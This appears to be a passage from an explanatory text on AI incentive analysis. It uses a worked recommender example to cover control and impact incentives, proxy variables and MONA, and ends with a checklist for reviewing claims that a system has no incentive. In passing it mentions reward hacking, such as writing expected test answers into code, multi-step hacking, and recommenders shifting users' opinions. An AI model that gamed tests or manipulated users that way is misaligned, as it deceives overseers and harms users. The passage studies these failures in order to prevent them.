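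MONA can't prevent a hack that takes one step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. It also loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2025 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time, but proposed it for later ones whose plans people can't evaluate. They describe the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA that drops the environment's own reward and keeps only the approval.

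### Influence as a side effect

The redesigned recommender's diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, so its posts can still change opinions as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues note that control incentives don't cover side effects, and changing one invented number shows how large these can be. Suppose moderate users click 6 times on political posts instead of 4, with everything else the same. The system now predicts that a moderate user will click 6 times on political posts and 5 times on apolitical ones, so it shows political posts to everyone. Afterwards 70 per cent of users are polarised, the same share as if the system maximised real clicks.

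There is still no control incentive on opinions in this model. If each user kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, predicted clicks would stay at 6.4 on average. The system polarises people because the posts they already like are polarising. The redesign removes the incentive to change opinions, for example by showing a post that gets few clicks now but makes users easier to please later. It does not prevent the best choice from changing opinions as a side effect. If every available post changes opinions, the system will change them whatever objective it has.

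Carey defines the impact incentive to cover these cases. The modeller chooses a baseline policy π′, a distance measure δ between values of a variable W, and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W^π, W^{π′})] > c,

where W^π is the value of W under π. In the example, let the baseline be apolitical posts for everyone, and let δ be 1 when a user's opinion differs between the two policies and 0 when it doesn't. The 60 per cent of users who are persuadable end up with different opinions, so the expected distance is 0.6, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that. (The thesis prints the definition with W restricted to variables that do not descend from the decision. This must be a slip, since no policy could change such a variable.)

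A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on W exactly when both W and some utility descend from the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. If W doesn't descend from the decision, it takes the same value under every policy. If no utility descends from the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal agent can follow the baseline and have no impact on W. To show that the two conditions are sufficient, Carey uses a copying model again. The decision's value passes along one path to W and along another to the utility, so an optimal agent must choose 1, which sets W to 1, while a baseline that chooses 0 leaves W at 0.

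If the decision can affect at least one utility, this criterion flags everything that the decision can affect. It therefore flags influenced opinions both before and after the redesign. To avoid this, a designer has to stop the decision from affecting the variable, which for a recommender would mean not showing people anything that could change their minds.

Limiting the size of the impact is more realistic. An impact measure adds a penalty to the objective for moving W away from a baseline value. W now affects the utility, so the agent has a control incentive on W and a reason to hold it in place. According to Carey, a path-specific objective is suitable if the designers don't want the system to manipulate users but don't mind users finding new interests. They need an impact measure if outside groups are using the platform to push people towards extremism and they want the system to counteract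 this.

### When another variable acts as a proxy

Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable makes little practical difference if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

Suppose political posts both polarise users and teach them political slogans, while apolitical posts do neither. In the logs, users with neither effect click 5 times and users with both click 10 times. One predictor attributes the extra 5 clicks to opinions and another to knowing the slogans. Both fit the logs perfectly, because no user in them has one effect without the other. The designers now hold opinions at their original value but let knowledge of slogans vary, since they see no harm in it. The first predictor then gives 5 clicks whichever posts the system shows. The second gives 10 for political posts, so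 a system that uses it shows them and polarises users, which the change was meant to prevent.

The test correctly finds no incentive to control opinions in the second system, and finds one to control slogans. A reviewer who looked only at the result for opinions would miss the problem. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt connect this problem to work by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who pointed out that a system may systematically influence a delicate variable that shares information with its utility even when it has no incentive to do so.

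More varied data help only partly. If a few users know the slogans without having changed their minds, the predictor can learn from them, but the system then chooses posts for everyone based on an unusual minority. The designers can also protect slogans, and then other variables that change with opinions. Protecting each one also removes some legitimate information, because knowing about a subject is part of what makes a post on it interesting. If they protected every path through which posts affect clicks, the objective would no longer depend on the posts.

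### Reviewing a claim that a system has no incentive

Someone assessing such a claim can work through the checks below. The first six concern the claim about the incentive, and the last three concern what the system may do even if the claim is true.

1. Ask which decision, which variable and which utility the claim is about. Without all three, there is nothing to test.
2. List every signal that shapes the system, including the ones used to tune it and to choose between versions. None of them should be the protected variable or a descendant of it. A team that trains on predicted clicks and then releases whichever version gets the most real clicks has put the old objective back.
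3. Ask for the reason behind each arrow that the diagram leaves out.
4. Find out whether the claim rests on a missing path or on numbers that cancel, as with the compensated shutdown instruction. Only a missing path survives small errors in the numbers.
5. If the objective uses a predictor or a baseline, ask what data it comes from. A predictor trained on users whom the old system had already influenced may reproduce the old behaviour. A baseline that responds to the agent's own action restores the path.
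6. Look for variables that change together with the protected one, and check whether the objective depends on any of them.
7. Measure the influence directly. Show one random group of users the system's choices and another group a harmless baseline, then compare the protected variable in the two groups. Carey notes that experiments can measure a difference between these distributions without any knowledge of what a particular user would have done otherwise.
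8. Run the same comparison for a policy that chooses at random. If the variable still moves in a harmful direction, the designers need limits on the available actions or an impact measure, because a better-chosen objective won't be enough.
9. Ask for evidence that the trained system pursues the objective in the diagram. MONA, for instance, removes the reward for multi-step hacking, but a model may still do it if it picked up the goal elsewhere. Behavioural tests like those in the previous section bear on this more directly than the diagram does.
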